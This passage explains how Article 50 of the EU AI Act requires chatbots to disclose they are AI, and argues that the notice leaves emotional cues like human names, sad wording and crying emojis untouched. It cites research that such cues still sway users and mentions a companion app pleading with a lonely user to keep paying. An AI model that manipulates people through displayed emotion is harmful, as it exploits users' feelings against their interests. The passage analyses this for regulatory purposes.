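In the European Union, people have had a right to know when they are talking to a machine since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires companies that provide such systems to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

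According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies should interpret that exception narrowly, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but the chatbot notice had no such delay.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty covers AI companions and robotic pets as well as ordinary chatbots. One purpose of the notice is to prevent over-reliance. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July and planned to adopt them formally only after translation into all the EU's languages.

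These rules deal with the human label, and Article 50 places no limit on human names, portraits, sad wording or emojis. Its one paragraph about emotion covers systems that detect people's feelings, not systems that display feelings. A chatbot called Jamie could say that it feels terrible, add a crying face and still comply, as long as it made clear that it was AI.

Such a notice would probably do little to weaken the effects of the cues. Li and colleagues gave everyone much the same notice, and all three cues still worked. The notice probably reduces generosity, but it does not cancel the effect of a sad message.

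The Commission points out that a system can satisfy Article 50 of the Act and still be illegal under Article 5. That article prohibits, among other things, purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Coaxing a "don't worry" out of someone falls far short of that threshold. A companion app that pleads with a lonely user to keep paying might come closer, but only the EU's Court of Justice can say authoritatively where the line falls. Wieringa's proposal would regulate the display of emotion directly, without requiring proof of significant harm.
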